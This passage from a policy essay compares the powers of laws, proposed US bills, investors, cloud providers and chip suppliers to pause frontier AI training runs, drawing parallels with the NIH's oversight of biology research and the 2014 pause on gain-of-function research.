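The Commission can also make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power applies to models on the European market, and the Act generally does not cover research and development before a model reaches that market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which could be before training ends. But the Commission has no clear power to stop the training, and it probably could not act against a model that a company used only in its own American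 offices. That is a serious gap if the main worry is a company using its newest model to build the next one.

California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier developers. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish the framework they use to manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. A violation can cost up to $1 million. Anthropic earned that much about every 15 minutes, on average, in the year to September. New York's RAISE Act, which sets similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law gives the state power to order a developer to stop training.

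Reporting laws have some value, since California can now find out more about AI developers than NIH ever knew about most biotechnology companies. But the documents companies produce may not describe what those companies do. thezvi accuses Anthropic of writing a framework to satisfy California's law while treating its own scaling policy as the real one.

Congress could also override the state laws with a federal one. Amodei opposes this for frontier safety laws. He wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he thinks a company that obeys it should still be liable for harm it causes through negligence.

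### Bills that could stop a training run

The bill with the most bipartisan support is probably the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in June. It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. It would require developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. It would also let the secretary of commerce issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

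Such an order could stop a training run regardless of who paid for it. But the danger has to be imminent, and officials often recognize that too late. Neither the 2014 gain-of-function pause nor Anthropic's six-week delay would have met this test. The 2014 pause was based on a general fear of accidents, not on evidence that one was about to happen.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would stop much more. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need permits, based on a threshold the agency could keep updating, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*. The bill would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence, including systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across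 a broad range of tasks. Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The definition would cause arguments like those over gain-of-function research. Some people already think the best models match human performance on many tasks, and the ban would cover a system that someone could "easily" modify to do so. A developer might not know whether building a model was a crime until the model was finished.

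Amodei would give the government power, after a defined administrative process, to block releases and internal training that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. He also wants every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland supports the government's blocking power despite "many huge problems", because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

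| | Status in early December 2026 | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August | No clear power; can restrict or recall models on the European market |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No; published frameworks, incident reports and fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No; similar duties to California's |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Yes, by emergency order, if the risk is imminent and catastrophic |
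| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in Congress | Yes, for all advanced development until an agency is ready, then through permits |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Planned by Representative Ted Lieu | Could order systems shut down after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Amodei's proposals | Published essay | Yes, if training poses an unacceptable risk |

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an Associated Press report, described the Sanders–Casar bill in September as unlikely to pass. The elections have improved its chances, but not by enough to overcome a veto. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. To override a veto, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, if everyone voted.

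A narrower law may have a better chance. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the veto as a reason for Congress to settle on light rules. Such a compromise might include an emergency power but almost certainly not a general pause.

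Some conservatives take the dangers seriously but do not trust a federal agency with this much power. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* warns that politics could influence which systems may proceed. This fear is reasonable given the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, since a judge found that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech. An agency could hurt a company much more by refusing it a training permit than by excluding it from military contracts.

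### Are data centres easier to regulate than laboratories?

Regulators would have far fewer places to watch in AI than in biology. NIH had about 25,000 recipients to supervise in 1976. Officials found the Reedley laboratory only by chance. Frontier training takes place in large data centres that can use as much electricity as a town. A law that bound the main owners of these data centres and a few developers would cover most frontier training in the United States.

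Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power, unlike data or algorithms, is easy to detect and measure, and that suppliers can withhold it from particular users. A few companies also control the supply of advanced chips.

A limit on computing power could avoid a major problem with the 2014 pause in biology. That pause depended on predictions about each experiment, whereas inspectors could measure computing power. Lifland wants to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei would rather block models that reach dangerous levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. His rule targets the danger more directly, but it requires the same kind of contested judgement that divided NIH's leaders from their staff in 2025.

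A fixed cap on computing power would miss a growing number of dangerous models, because better methods let developers train equally capable models with less of it. Lowering the cap would bring in universities and small companies, and the regulator would lose the advantage of having only a few places to watch. A cap on large training runs would also leave out the smaller experiments that Anthropic continued during its delay.

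Data centres in other countries are also easier to find than to control. Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China, according to Lau and colleagues. American officials could see a large data centre there by satellite, but they would have no more right to enter it than NIH had to enter the Wuhan institute.

Data centres receive a large public benefit through the tax system, because companies deduct much of the cost of their buildings and chips from their taxable income. In July Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make tax benefits for data centres depend on efficiency and sustainability standards. Congress could attach safety terms for training in the same way, and a company spending $200 billion a year might care far more about the deduction than about a federal contract. This funding condition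 would reach frontier developers, but it would need an act of Congress, and a developer could still choose to pay the extra tax.

### Investors, cloud providers and chip suppliers

Private companies can also attach conditions to money, computing power or chips. Until October 2025, for example, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI limited what Microsoft could train by barring it from independently pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work. The purpose was commercial, but a contract could also impose a safety limit if both sides wanted one.

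**Investors** have the most power over a developer that loses money. OpenAI recently relied on them for more than half of its spending, which makes it more dependent on its funders than many universities are on NIH. A large investor could demand a pause as a condition of the next payment. But this would reduce the value of its own shares, and rivals in which it had no stake could use the time to catch up. In a catastrophe, an investor would lose at most its investment, while the public would bear the rest of the damage.

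Anthropic's investors have less influence now because the company already had plenty of cash and raised another $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. It is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh the public interest against profit, so its shareholders would find it harder to insist on speed.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning newspapers reported the six-week delay. This is weak evidence that investors welcomed a pause, because the company had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus. Tech Trenches adds that index funds had to buy the shares that day.

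**Cloud providers** could write a safety standard into their contracts and cut off a customer that broke it. A pause would cost Anthropic more than its suppliers, because Anthropic has promised to pay for much of its computing power whether or not it uses it. But a provider that imposed strict terms would probably lose the next contract, so providers have little reason to try. Google, which rents computing power to Anthropic and has invested in it, also trains competing models. If Google stopped a rival's training run, few people would believe that safety was the only reason.

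The providers could act together to avoid losing customers to one another, but competitors who agree to restrict what they sell may break antitrust law. Developers who agreed to pause would face the same risk. The administration seems alert to this kind of problem, since Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to win rules that form a protective "moat" around them. Congress could exempt agreements on safety from antitrust law.

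If the law changed so that courts could hold cloud providers responsible for harm from models trained on their machines, providers would have a stronger motive to find out what their customers were training and how they guarded it. Their insurers would also want to know. The result might resemble the effect of the NIH Guidelines on drug companies, with careful records and accepted standards but few pauses.

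**Chip suppliers** are even fewer. Almost any developer would fall behind if Nvidia refused to sell to it. The company has signed the White House accord, but it earns more when developers train more.

The government's export rules already control where Nvidia sells its most advanced chips, regardless of who pays. Congress may tighten these rules before January, according to Crowell & Moring, and Amodei supports three bills that would do so. A similar law could bar chip suppliers from selling to American developers that lack a training permit. Suppliers would then enforce the condition for the government, as DNA suppliers will when they screen their customers' orders. Export controls alone would not pause AI development in the United States, but they could address the objection that China would overtake American companies during a pause.

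### Whether to pause at all

People who want a pause disagree about how long it should last. Sanders and Casar would allow most advanced development to resume under permits but would never allow superintelligence. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiate an international slowdown. The pause is meant to gain time and persuade China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without letting China win.

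Amodei regards stopping or pausing development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it and believes that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this, or how the company would discover that it was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country.

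Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, also want to keep building. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for shared safety standards and limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. The Trump administration opposes sweeping legislation because it wants to promote domestic AI development, and Trump has praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

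Supporters of a pause have sometimes cited biology as a precedent. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. A footnote listed gain-of-function research among the technologies that society had paused. This precedent was weaker than it looked because the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research stopped only federal money, while the letter asked privately financed companies to stop. No leading developer announced a pause in response.

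The dispute between Amodei and Lifland depends largely on how much time safety research needs. Amodei estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If a few months of extra care could make the next models safe, an American law might be enough, and export controls could protect the lead while the law was in force. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the lead, so any lasting slowdown would have to include China. No American statute, contract or funding condition can bind a Chinese developer that uses its own money and chips, just as none can bind Laboratory E.
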